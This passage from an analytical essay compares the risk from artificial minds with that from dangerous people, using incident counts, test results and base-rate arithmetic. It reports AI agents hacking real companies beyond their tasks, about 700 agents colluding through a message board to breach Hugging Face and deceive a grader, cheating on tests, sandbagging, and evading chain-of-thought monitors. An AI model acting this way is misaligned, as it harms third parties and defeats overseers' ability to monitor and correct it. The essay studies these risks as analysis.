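Anthropic first searched 141,006 runs in which a model could have reached the internet, and about one in 23,500 involved a break-in. It later found a fourth incident, from January 2026, among runs that the first search had missed. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, or logs of what a model did, and found nothing else as serious. The total was then seven runs with break-ins, or about one in 69 million transcripts. The apparent rate had fallen by a factor of nearly 3,000, even though the number of known break-ins had risen.

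The second figure is lower because most of the added transcripts gave a model little or no opportunity to attack anybody. Many came from tests that had nothing to do with hacking. The most useful denominator would be the number of runs in which breaking into a real company was both possible and helpful for the task, but Anthropic has not published that number. It is probably closer to 141,006 than to 481 million, but 141,006 is still likely too large, since a model could have internet access without having any use for it.

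### A mistake or a bad disposition?

In July, Anthropic defended its models, which had attacked real companies. It said the models had mistaken the companies for simulated ones, so the fault lay more with the set-up than with the models' values.

Anthropic has since withdrawn much of this defence. Its researchers replayed the transcripts from chosen points, sometimes changing the evidence the model saw, to check whether it would act differently. When they made it clearer that Mythos 5 was on the real internet, it more readily acknowledged that people might be harmed, but it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of Mythos 5, shown the same evidence without the history of the task, were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. Anthropic concluded that the model had been interpreting evidence in whatever way let it continue.

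The other models reacted differently. Claude Opus 4.7 realised that its target was a real company but assumed this was part of the exercise. It went ahead with the attack much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised it. An internal research model stopped on its own once it understood that its victim was real, which Anthropic had originally found encouraging. But it kept attacking in most of the replays, so its original decision to stop may have been luck.

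These replays estimate how likely an AI system was to act as it did, whereas a single run shows only what it did once. Studies of human violence have no equivalent, because a criminologist cannot put a murderer back in the same situation a hundred times to see how often he kills. Replays can make the record look worse, as they did for the research model, or better, if a notorious failure turns out to have been a fluke.

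Anthropic calls the two faults it found biased reasoning and recklessness. It found no sign that any of the models had goals beyond the assigned task, worked with other agents or tried to escape oversight. The faults are closer to the indirect kind of dangerous disposition, which requires no hatred of anyone, than to a wish to harm humanity. The damage in these cases was limited partly because the models could win the exercise without causing much.

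The incidents also bear on the dispute between Byrnes and Amodei about how further training affects motives. AISI found that the deception in its tests was a by-product of an agent persistently trying to finish its task, as Byrnes would predict. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio suspects that OpenAI's training rewarded cheating that its automatic graders missed (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*).

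Anthropic's evidence is less favourable to Byrnes. Its researchers found examples of biased reasoning during reinforcement learning, but these did not become more frequent as training continued. The fault has generally become rarer from one released model to the next, and adding exercises meant to teach good behaviour reduced it. Anthropic could not find a single cause for what Mythos 5 did. In a simulated version of one of these situations, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 still misbehaved about 30% of the time. Anthropic is cautious about applying this result to the real world, because the newer models acted harmfully only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated.

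### Reports without a denominator

Outside these investigations, most of the record consists of incidents that somebody happened to notice and chose to publish. Forlini counts 19 on a page where OpenAI lists such incidents, the earliest from January 2026 and the latest from 6 October. In one, a model bypassed the controls on a government website and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. In another, a model paid for something with cryptocurrency from a wallet that the testers had not given it. In both cases, the model's written reasoning included doubts about whether it should be doing this. Most of these incidents happened in May or June, and OpenAI did not discover or disclose them until months later.

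Anthropic has made similar disclosures. On 9 October, it disclosed that its agents had sent a false murder tip to the Philadelphia police and submitted a federal form after being told not to, according to *AI Agents Filed False Murder Tip, Broke Rules* (Cross, 2026). A false murder tip could do real damage to an innocent person, but it is far from a catastrophe. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reports that OpenAI disclosed on 18 November that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorized recipient. The agent never ran the scripts, so whether this should count as an incident depends on whether one is counting intentions or harm.

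Attempts to count all such cases have produced very different totals. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* describes a list kept by the security company Manifold, which contains 59 publicly reported incidents between July 2025 and September 2026, or about four a month. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research organisation whose figures the Hindustan Times quotes, recorded 11.3 incidents a day in the 30 days to 7 August 2026. That is about 340 in a month, more than eighty times Manifold's average. The periods differ, and August followed a busy July, but this cannot explain most of the gap, so the two organisations must be counting different things.

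Cross also cites a survey by Salt Security, in which nearly half of security and technology professionals said that an AI agent had taken an unauthorised action in the past year, or that they suspected one had. The survey uses another unit, the workplace, which makes the problem look very widespread because a company with one bad run in ten thousand counts the same as a company where agents misbehave every day. The figure also includes suspected cases, which are weaker evidence than confirmed ones, and Salt Security sells protection against this kind of problem.

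These counts can't be converted into a rate per run, because nobody has published the number of runs in which similar trouble could have occurred. They also miss many incidents that go unnoticed or unreported. More journalists and engineers have been looking for incidents since the Hugging Face attack, so a rising count may partly reflect closer attention. Manifold found that only 12% of disclosures gave the exact model and version, so it is hard to tell which designs are responsible.

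### From provoked rates to everyday danger

AISI's 8% figure does not hold in ordinary use, where it would mean millions of attacks a day. AISI reports no clear indication of similar behaviour outside tests. Its test conditions explain much of the difference. To find the limits of what the models could do, staff had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. OpenAI points out that the instructions named the networks the agents could attack and several they could not, but did not explain what the agents could use the internet for. The programmer Simon Willison wrote that AISI had accidentally attacked other companies.

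These excuses don't cover every case, since AISI found that an agent sometimes behaved this way even when it had everything it needed to solve the challenge properly. But the excuses do explain why the rate of bad behaviour in tests designed to provoke it is a poor estimate of everyday danger. Testers seek out the situations in which a model is most likely to fail, just as car makers deliberately crash cars to test them.

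The relation between the two rates is a weighted average. If s is the share of runs that take place under provoking conditions, then

overall rate = s × provoked rate + (1 − s) × ordinary rate.

An AI system that acts dangerously in 8% of runs in a test designed to provoke it may do so far less often in actual use. If, to use invented numbers, one actual run in 100,000 resembles the test and the rest turn dangerous one time in a billion, the overall rate is about one in 1.25 million, roughly 100,000 times lower than in the test. Almost all of the dangerous runs would be among the few that resemble the test, so a survey of ordinary conversations would miss them.

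Developers rely on this difference when they judge their own products. Anthropic thinks the faults it found are unlikely to appear in ordinary use, where nobody has told Claude to carry out a cyberattack. It also thinks the filters on one of its released models would have blocked all three break-ins it studied in depth. Anthropic is well informed because it can see its own records, but it also sells the product, and its first account of these incidents was too generous to its models.

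Everyday rates can mislead in the opposite direction, because s is not fixed. In ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI*, Zack Korman, who runs an AI security firm, says that an agent is unlikely to commit a crime in the background while you are chatting with it, but that the risk goes up dramatically if you give it a long and difficult task and walk away. If customers did this more often and s rose from one in 100,000 to one in 1,000, the overall rate in the example would rise a hundredfold to about one in 12,500 without any change to the model, and last year's excellent record would be out of date.

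Models also change, so a base rate drawn from earlier ones can mislead. Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* reports that AISI, in its first review of trends in December 2025, had found no harmful spontaneous behaviour in any model it had tested. Less than eight months later, the agents in AISI's hacking challenge attacked real people. AISI admits that it had judged open internet access to be an acceptable risk with earlier models and did not revisit the decision quickly enough.

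A more capable model can be more dangerous even if its dispositions are no worse. The harmful code in AISI's incident failed because a maintainer was suspicious, and AISI says that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided. A model that was better at hacking or lying might have succeeded in the same number of attempts. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* describes a simulated company network that AISI spent five months building and expected to withstand every model released in 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol never broke in, but GPT-6.2 Astra did in all 12 of its attempts, at a typical cost of $168.

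No AI system has yet caused catastrophic harm. Dividing that record into smaller units, such as single answers, lowers the upper bound on the risk per unit but not on the risk for a whole year. Suppose that people get a billion answers from AI systems in a year and none leads to a catastrophe. By the rule of three, the chance per answer could still be as high as three in a billion. At that rate, another billion answers next year would lead to three catastrophes on average, with about a 95% chance of at least one. Counting the same year as 365 safe days gives a bound of 3/365 per day, which also works out to three expected catastrophes in the next year.

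The bound is the highest rate that the record doesn't rule out. There may be good reasons to think the true rate is far lower, but they have to come from evidence other than the number of answers. For a developer about to release a new design, the relevant count is the number of comparable designs, which is smaller still. If, for illustration, there have been fifty and none has caused a catastrophe, the chance that the next one will could be as high as 6% by the rule of three. This assumes that the next design is typical of the series, but it will probably be more capable than any of the fifty.

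## Could one dangerous artificial mind do more harm than one dangerous person?

A person who wants to do great harm has one body, which can be in only one place and can be locked up. He has to sleep, and he is unlikely to be dangerous for more than about fifty years. He may need years to learn biology or how to lead an army, and he can pass that knowledge on only by teaching it. To do harm on a large scale, he also needs helpers, who may refuse, make mistakes or inform on him. Tyrants overcame some of these limits by taking control of states, but they still grew old and needed people to obey them.

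An artificial mind lacks most of these limits or has them in a weaker form:

| Limit on a dangerous person | How far it applies to an artificial mind |
|---|---|
| One body | It can run as many copies as there are computers available to it |
| Sleep | It can work without a break |
| Lifespan | A single run may last only hours or days, but a later copy can pick up its notes and carry on |
| Slow learning | Training takes months, but every copy starts with all the skills it produced |
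| Willing helpers | Copies may help one another, though most physical work still requires people or robots |

Unlike people, artificial minds depend on chips and electricity that belong to somebody, who can usually switch them off. To get round this, a rogue system would have to steal computing power or earn the money to rent it. In Quillette's *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?*, Hanson expects AI populations to grow so easily that AIs' wages would stay near subsistence. He means this as a reason not to fear an AI revolt over wages, but it also implies that a rogue system with a modest income could support a large workforce of copies.

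The missing limits probably matter most today in hacking, because an AI system can do the whole job through a computer. One of AISI's hacking tests is The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. AISI reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. In AISI's results from May 2026, a later version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished it in 3 of 10. The later version also completed Cooling Tower, a second simulated attack that no model had solved before, in 3 of 10 attempts. A newer OpenAI model has since broken into another AISI network in all 12 attempts, so these figures are probably out of date.

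The Decoder points out that The Last Ones had no active defenders or security monitoring, and that models were not penalized for actions that would have set off alarms on a real network. So the results show that models can carry out a long attack, but not that they could do so against a well-guarded company. However, AISI found that models got further when they had more computing power, and that performance had not levelled off even for the best.

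A success rate for one attempt also understates what many copies could do. If a model succeeds in 3 attempts out of 10 and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of ten copies succeeds is

1 − 0.7^10 ≈ 97%.

A real attacker would probably be less successful than this, because early failures might alert the defenders and copies of one model may all get stuck at the same step.

### A million minds or a million copies

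The earlier comparison of independent minds with identical copies also holds at a larger scale. Suppose people run a million artificial minds, each with a one-in-a-million chance of being dangerous. If the minds are independent, the chance that at least one is dangerous is about 63%. If they are all copies of one design, there is a one-in-a-million chance that all of them are dangerous, and otherwise none is. The expected number of dangerous minds is one in both cases.

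Which case is worse depends on how many dangerous minds it takes to cause a catastrophe. If one is enough, for instance because it can design and release a plague by itself, the independent minds are about 630,000 times as risky as the copies. If it takes a thousand working together, the chance that enough of the independent minds turn out dangerous is about one in 10^2568, while the risk from the copies is still one in a million. The two cases are about equally risky if it takes nine dangerous minds, and the copies are riskier if it takes more.

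Real developers are somewhere in between, with a number of designs and many copies of each. The table keeps the total at a million minds and varies the number of designs:

| Designs | Copies of each | Chance of at least one dangerous mind | Chance of at least 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 10 | 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
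| 2,000 | 500 | 1 in 500 | 1 in 500,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 63% | practically zero |

If a catastrophe takes a thousand dangerous minds, adding designs at first increases the risk, because each new design is another chance to produce a dangerous one, and any dangerous one has enough copies to cause the catastrophe by itself. The risk peaks at a thousand designs. With two thousand, no design has enough copies on its own, so two of them would have to be dangerous, and the risk falls by a factor of 500. Variety therefore protects people only if no single design has enough copies to cause a catastrophe. The most popular models are probably far from meeting that condition, because customers run so many copies of each.

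The table also assumes that designs go wrong independently, which is doubtful because rival companies train their models on much the same text and with similar methods. If there were a one-in-10,000 chance that a shared method makes every design dangerous, the total risk would be at least one in 10,000, however many designs there were.

The number of dangerous minds needed to cause a catastrophe also depends on how many others resist them. A thousand dangerous agents might achieve very little against 999,000 harmless ones that are trying to stop them. If all million are dangerous, nobody of comparable ability is left to resist. So the last column could overstate the danger from a mixed population, but probably not from minds that all share one design.

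### Why AIs might not join forces

These calculations assume that dangerous minds would act as a team, so that ten thousand of them would be ten thousand times as strong as one. Carlsmith's *Does AI risk “other” the AIs?* considers Hanson's complaint that people who fear AI treat it as a hostile tribe. In a January 2024 comment on the essay, Matthew Barnett argued that it had missed an important part of this complaint, which is that AIs would not naturally unite against humanity.

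Barnett compares AIs to clever people, who could perhaps defeat everyone else if they united, but don't, because they have different interests and hardly think of themselves as a group. He expects AIs to be divided too, with AIs and humans on both sides of future struggles for power. He thinks this applies even to copies of one model. Ajeya Cotra, an AI safety researcher, had written a story about an AI takeover in which "Alex" sometimes means one copy and sometimes all of them. Barnett thinks this assumes that the copies would act together, when the story ought to explain why they would.

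He adds that conspiracies are hard to keep secret. Whoever plans a violent takeover has to tell others about it, and "each person you inform is a chance for your plan to be exposed." If each recruit has a chance r of reporting the plot, and recruits decide independently, the chance that a plot with n recruits stays secret is

(1 − r)^n.

A plot with 700 recruits has less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of staying secret if one recruit in a hundred would report it. If only one in a thousand would, that chance rises to about 50%. The risk of being reported is a serious obstacle for human plotters, and it would also be a serious obstacle for a varied population of AIs.

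The risk that a recruit will report the plot may be much less of an obstacle for copies, since they are unlikely to decide independently. Suppose one design in a hundred always reports a plot and the other ninety-nine never do. The average recruit still has a 1% chance of reporting, but a plot among copies of a single design now has a 99% chance of staying secret, whether it has seven members or seven million. Copies can respond alike to the same invitation even if they have different goals. Barnett is right that they need not want the same things, since one may be working for a bank and another for the bank's rival.

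Barnett also doubts that an AI trained to catch deception in other AIs would side with them against humans, because it would not see itself as "an AI" in a fight with "the humans." A reader, Nick K., replied that this assumes many of the AIs would be robustly aligned, meaning they would reliably pursue what people want. If they weren't, he thought, the outcome for humans would be much the same even if the AIs didn't unite. History offers some support for this. European empires fought one another for centuries while taking land from native peoples, who gained little from the rivalry.

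Hanson argues that law and self-interest would restrain AIs, as they restrain people. Working adults could band together to kill retired people and take their property. He thinks they don't mainly because they fear being punished and worry that one violent seizure would make it easier for others to do the same to them. Barnett similarly expects AIs that don't share our goals to campaign for legal rights instead of trying to overthrow governments. He also thinks it more likely than not that no single AI will ever be strong enough to overthrow governments by surprise.

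Carlsmith objects that Hanson takes too much for granted here. Laws against murder protect people partly because the state has more force than any murderer, and it is unclear why they would still protect people if AIs held most of the force. Powerful AIs might well keep the laws that protected them from one another and drop those that protected humans.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is the best real test of these arguments so far. Two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI studying it. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes how agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart organised themselves into a group.

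OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on a hacking test called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into a program through one particular flaw and retrieve a hidden code. The test's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of the programs cannot be broken into that way. Agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat, and one discovered it could leave messages for others in a shared store of software. Three hours after its first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. Roughly 1,200 agents eventually used this message board, exchanging over 70,000 messages and files in less than a week.

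The agents soon worked out how to generate the codes without solving the tasks. But they wrongly believed that an automatic grader would read the records of their work and reject codes obtained by cheating, so they tried to deceive the grader. Some thought that private data held by Hugging Face might reveal how it worked. On 11 July, an agent found a way to extract data from Hugging Face's servers, and hundreds of others dropped their own projects to help.

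About 700 of the 1,200 agents (58%) took part in the attack at some stage, but some of the 1,200 were not running when the attack took off. Of the 533 that were active on the board during that period, more than 90% quickly joined. The 700 were at most a few per cent of all the agents OpenAI launched, though most of the others never found the board and so never had to choose whether to join.

The agents' written reasoning gives some idea of why they joined the attack. The investigators had an AI model sort the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, but did not have time to check the results carefully. The model recorded several motives for most agents, including an interest in the grader for 97, an interest in solutions or records of other attempts for 89, and a wish to help the other agents for 21. The investigators found no sign that the agents thought the attack was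 allowed. One agent acknowledged that the attack was outside the scope of the task, then reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

The attack does not appear to have been motivated by hatred of humans. An employee who helped write Hugging Face's account of it said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and was behaving somewhat cautiously, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI attributes the attack mainly to an internal research model about as large as GPT-5.6 Sol, and says that the models were running with reduced safeguards.

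The attack counts against Barnett's view of copies in one important respect, because the agents began with separate tasks and no instructions to work together, yet within hours they were treating one another as colleagues. Some gave up their own chance of success to help the group. For example, agents with little time left ran experiments likely to ruin their own tasks so that others could learn from the results. Others recruited more agents and pressured those who hesitated. One agent sent out hundreds of assignments, and many recipients passed parts of the work on to others.

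Recruiting other agents did not expose the plot either. The investigators searched about 1,300 records and found between three and six agents that had considered alerting a human, but none that had tried. If 1,200 independent recruits had all kept quiet, the rule of three would put the chance of any one reporting below 0.25%. But about 95% of the attackers were copies of the same model, so their silence is much closer to one observation than to 1,200. Some of the agents that considered reporting saw no way to do so. A simple channel for reporting trouble might have changed this, and it would take little effort to test.

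Barnett could reply that the agents had an unusually strong reason to cooperate. Many of them were stuck on the same test and expected to face the same grader, so a trick that worked for one would work for the rest. But copies employed by rival companies would often gain from each other's failure. One OpenAI researcher also said that training had taught the agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain much of their cooperation. If so, the cooperation came from a training choice that developers might be able to change.

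Some agents dissented. One judged the attack malicious and refused to take part. Another asked the board whether it should email a researcher to request access to his data. A third objected that this would be social engineering (tricking people into giving access), and the second agent dropped the idea. These are small examples of AI systems restraining one another, as Barnett would expect, but they barely affected the attack.

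The agents also coordinated imperfectly. They overwrote each other's work and were confident in theories that had very little evidence. One gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan, then took their silence as consent. After an agent accidentally impersonated another, some began signing their messages cryptographically, but at least one seems to have trusted a signature without checking it. Still, together they achieved things that the investigators think one agent of similar ability could not have, even if it ran for a very long time. In the earlier arithmetic, a thousand agents working together were worth more than a thousand times one agent.

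About 5% of the attackers were copies of a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Both models came from OpenAI, however, so the attack provides no evidence about whether models from different companies would cooperate as readily. The agents joined a scheme to cheat on a test, and the investigators did not study whether they would have been willing to cause more severe harm, such as killing people.

According to OpenAI, agents had already used the same software to communicate in unexpected ways in May, before the attack. On 6 July, after agents had caused an outage, OpenAI replaced the system and erased the messages on it. By 8 July, new agents had set up two more message boards, and the agent that set up the second did not know about the first. Breaking up a human gang removes its leaders and frightens its members, but the new agents were copies with the same tendencies in the same situation, so they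 formed the group again without any memory of the old one.

### Whether others could contain a rogue

Societies live with violent people because they can usually contain them. The police outnumber any one criminal, neighbours notice strange behaviour, and the thought of prison deters most people. Hanson expects similar protection from a world with many AIs. Many organisations would supply them, the best AI in each field would have rivals of nearly equal ability, and companies would test their products because they would be liable for any damage. He thinks the worst failures would resemble military coups or managers stealing from a firm's owners, which are bad but usually do not threaten the rest of the world.

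Hugging Face contained the attack on its systems. The company caught the intrusion, shut it out and notified the police before it knew who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. It also used AI in its defence. The agents had carried out tens of thousands of actions over a weekend, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), far too many for a few engineers to trace by hand. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* says the company used a Chinese model, GLM 5.2, to reconstruct about 17,600 events. Hugging Face found no sign that the agents had altered any public models or datasets.

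But the defence was slow and partly lucky. By the time Hugging Face locked the agents out on 13 July, they had gained administrator control over parts of its internal systems and could have changed its private source code. Most of the agents, including the attack's main coordinators, had already stopped running early on 12 July. Wijk and colleagues think that some unexpected outside process shut them down. Copies have a weakness that human criminals lack, because a shared off switch can stop hundreds of them at once. But it seems that nobody deliberately used one to end this attack.

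The safeguards on commercial models also hindered the defenders. Hugging Face turned to GLM 5.2 because other companies' guardrails could not distinguish its staff from attackers. The attacking agents were running without the filters that normally block hacking. If this is typical, rules meant to keep AI systems harmless could put harmless systems at a disadvantage against a rogue one, unless developers give trusted defenders fuller access. OpenAI has since given Hugging Face such access.

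Company incentives did not work as well as Hanson hoped either. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and leaving their test environments. OpenAI took the risk, but much of the damage fell on somebody else. Hanson allows for this case and suggests stronger liability law and perhaps compulsory insurance. These could make developers more careful about break-ins, but they would do less to prevent a catastrophe, because no company or insurer could pay for millions of deaths.

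The threat of punishment may also do less to deter the agents themselves. One group told an agent to go ahead with an experiment only if it accepted "permadeath," the permanent loss of its chance to finish its task, and the agent went ahead. Agents like this often believed they could no longer finish their tasks, so they had little to lose. Even so, an agent that expects its run to end within days has much less reason than a person to fear being shut down.

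The case for containment is strongest when the defenders differ from the attackers. Wijk and colleagues had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the records, although Sol had taken part in the attack. The researchers did not catch it lying, but it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was studying, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. A company that uses one model both to do its work and to watch for misconduct takes the same risk. Using several unrelated designs makes it less likely that a flaw in one will cause all the monitors to miss misconduct, but each new design is another chance of producing a dangerous one.

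How reliable the defence needs to be depends on how much harm a failure does. If defenders contain 99.9% of ten thousand rogue incidents a year, about ten will escape. People can tolerate that if an escape leads to stolen data, as they tolerate some unsolved burglaries, but not if it leads to a pandemic.

Some kinds of harm are also much easier to repair than others. A software company can send a fix to millions of computers within days, and Hugging Face rebuilt the machines the agents had compromised and replaced the stolen passwords. A vaccine against a new disease takes months to develop and distribute, and deaths in the meantime can't be undone. An artificial mind that was good at biology could therefore do irreversible harm with a much shorter head start than one that was only good at hacking.

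## Can makers detect and correct dangerous minds better than parents can?

When a short head start is enough for irreversible harm, the best time to stop a dangerous mind is before it can act. The maker of an artificial mind has ways to detect and correct danger that parents lack. To some extent, the maker can test the mind in thousands of emergencies to see whether it ever turns violent, look inside it for bad intentions, retrain it with different lessons if it turns out cruel, and recall it after release. The maker can also decide what the mind has access to. This is the best reason to think that building minds could be safer than having children.

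Pope applies the argument to training. People who work in computer security assume that an intelligent attacker will find any gap they leave. Pope thinks this security mindset is wrong for training an AI, because the training process isn't an attacker and developers can change the rewards if they don't like the results. He says it would also be a terrible way to raise children with good values. A critic who lived with three small children offered childproofing as a counterexample. Pope accepts that an AI that was already misaligned would be an adversary, so his argument is strongest early in training, before a model can work against its makers.

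Hanson argues in Quillette that an AI's values show constantly in its ordinary behaviour, and that its makers can also test it in unusual situations. He accepts that AIs might deceive people when they could get away with it. But he says people do this too, and organisations already deal with it by testing for deception and watching more closely when circumstances change quickly.

Copying makes some failures of artificial minds so dangerous, but it also helps makers detect and correct them. A test of one copy is informative about all the others, and a repair to the model repairs every copy that its developer runs. A teacher, by contrast, has to correct each child who bullies separately.

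### A model that failed its tests

OpenAI used this power in September 2026, when it dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests. It did not always report its actions accurately and tended to go beyond its authorised task without checking back. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* calls this a rare case of a major developer shelving a model for safety reasons.

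OpenAI can hold back a deceptive model until it finds out why the model deceives, which parents cannot do with an eighteen-year-old daughter who lies more than her older brother. According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, the company will look for the cause, reward the correct behaviour in further training, and build later GPT-6 models on the same base model.

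So tests can catch a bad model, and a company will sometimes act on them to its own disadvantage. But these faults were common enough to show up in ordinary testing, and a disposition to cause a catastrophe might not be. A model's good results also may not carry over to its successor. GPT-6 Astra never went beyond its authorised target on a test that OpenAI built after the Hugging Face attack, but less than a month after releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI judged its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, not good enough at staying within scope.

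The fault may also be hard to separate from persistence, which customers want. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model had become better at avoiding "model laziness," OpenAI's term for stopping before a task is complete. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was difficult to keep an agent within its permitted scope while still letting it push through obstacles. Parents have less reason to want a child who always persists after being told no.

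Cancelling a release doesn't prevent harm during testing, and the break-ins at Hugging Face and at the companies that Anthropic's models attacked all happened during tests. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes stricter isolation for new models and an alignment evaluation that they must pass before staff can use them. But a model has to run before anyone can evaluate it, so its makers need to contain it from the start, whereas parents don't need to contain a newborn.

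### Correcting known faults

Makers can retrain an artificial mind, which is probably the power parents would most like to have. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had Claude agents look for ways to correct ten known faults in other models, including deception, power seeking and sycophancy (agreeing with users regardless of the truth). The agents found methods that reduced all ten. The improvements held up on tests the agents had never seen, and the methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

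Anthropic, where part of the team works, says the methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap between each model's original score and a perfect one. The remaining gap matters a good deal when a single failure is serious. If a model originally deceived people in 10% of cases, closing 96% of the gap would reduce that to 0.4%, and closing 26% would reduce it to 7.4%.

A weaker model could also help correct a stronger one. In about 60 hours, Claude Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the gap in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after full training. If this continues to work, makers may be able to correct minds more capable than the ones they already trust. Parents have no similar method, since a well-behaved child can do little to reform an adult sibling.

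Most of the models in the study were small, however, and Chen and colleagues did not check whether the improvements last through extensive further reinforcement learning. They also caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%, mostly by resubmitting the same model to get a higher score by chance. None of the study's reported successes came from these attempts. The agents did not try hard to avoid detection, and agents that did might have escaped it.

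The agents also need a test that measures the fault, and nobody has one for faults that are very rare or still unknown. The version on Anthropic's blog is titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, but the paper's title drops "Reliably" and limits the claim to well-characterized failures, which is more accurate. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes how work on the other failures could go wrong. Research by AI agents might look convincing but contain errors that neither the agents nor human reviewers notice, leaving developers confident that a misaligned model is safe. This could be worse than failing to find a fix, because developers who know they have failed can hold the model back.

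### When a model recognises a test

A bad test result usually means that something is wrong, but a good one is harder to interpret because a model may behave well only when it believes that someone is testing it. Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), written with OpenAI, reports that the rate of covert rule-breaking by OpenAI's o3 fell from 13% to 0.4% after training meant to stop such behavior. Apollo Research points out that the scores would look the same whether the training had removed the bad disposition or taught the model to hide it better.

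Some evidence supported the less comforting explanation. In the study, o3 broke fewer rules when it reasoned that it was in a test. In a separate experimental training run at OpenAI, without safety training, the share of answers in which a model's written reasoning mentioned being evaluated rose from 2.0% to 20.6%. The true share could be higher, since the model may have suspected a test without writing it down. But models often guessed the purpose of a test wrongly, and sometimes misbehaved even when they guessed right.

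Later work has not removed the worry. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) say in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that models' awareness of being evaluated has already influenced alignment test results. In July 2026, Apollo Research reported that the reinforcement learning that developers use for their products makes models more inclined to do whatever they believe their grader rewards.

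Children also behave better when adults are watching, but they lie badly at first, and their parents see them tired, ill or furious over many years. To hide a cruel disposition from her parents, a child would have to start before she could talk. An artificial mind, however, may already be good at pretending when its makers first test it.

Better tests can solve part of this problem. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes replaying real past conversations with a new model in place of the old one. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of these replays as tests, about the same as the 5.4% for real conversations, whereas it identified traditional tests correctly almost every time. The replays also predicted how often various kinds of misbehaviour would occur after release, with a median error of a factor of 1.5. The full study is *Predicting LLM Safety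 Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026).

Replays work because developers have a huge archive of ordinary conversations, but the archive contains no situations in which an AI system could have taken control of a country, because no system has been in one. OpenAI also warns that people may use a more capable model in new ways, which would make old conversations a poor guide to how it will behave.

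### Reading a model's reasoning

Makers have another source of evidence that parents lack, because many models write out their reasoning before they act. A person or another AI can read this "chain of thought" for signs of bad intentions. The record of the Hugging Face attack shows how much it can reveal.

OpenAI says its newest models are becoming harder to monitor through their written reasoning. GPT-6 Astra has more control than GPT-5.6 Sol over what it writes there and is less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected and sometimes got sabotage past OpenAI's internal monitors. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides messages in innocent-looking text. In OpenAI's tests, Astra was also better aligned than Sol overall, and it was flagged about half as often for serious misbehaviour in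 a simulation of more than 54,000 internal tasks.

It is harder to judge alignment when monitoring gets worse, because

number of flags = number of bad acts × share that monitors catch.

The number of flags would halve if Astra misbehaved half as often as Sol, or if it misbehaved just as often and the monitors caught half as large a share. A count of flags can't rule out the second explanation. But OpenAI has other evidence that Astra is better behaved, including tests that look at its actions, so missed misbehavior probably doesn't account for the whole drop.

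The change comes partly from the maker's choices. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI built Astra with looped Transformers, which run information through the same parts of a network repeatedly and can do more of the work outside the written reasoning. Several safety experts worried less about Astra itself than about the example it set, because other companies might take the technique further until nobody could follow a model's reasoning. According to Gizmodo, OpenAI researchers had co-written a 2025 paper that called monitoring a model's written reasoning valuable but "fragile." Parents have never been able to read a child's thoughts, so they have not come to rely on this kind of monitoring.

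### Three million clean trials

Some failures are too rare for ordinary testing to find, even if the model can't distinguish a test from real use. OpenAI says its replays cannot be expected to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a test of a million, but it would happen about a hundred times in a billion real conversations.

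By the rule of three, to show that the chance of failure is below one in a million, testers need

3 ÷ 0.000001 = 3,000,000

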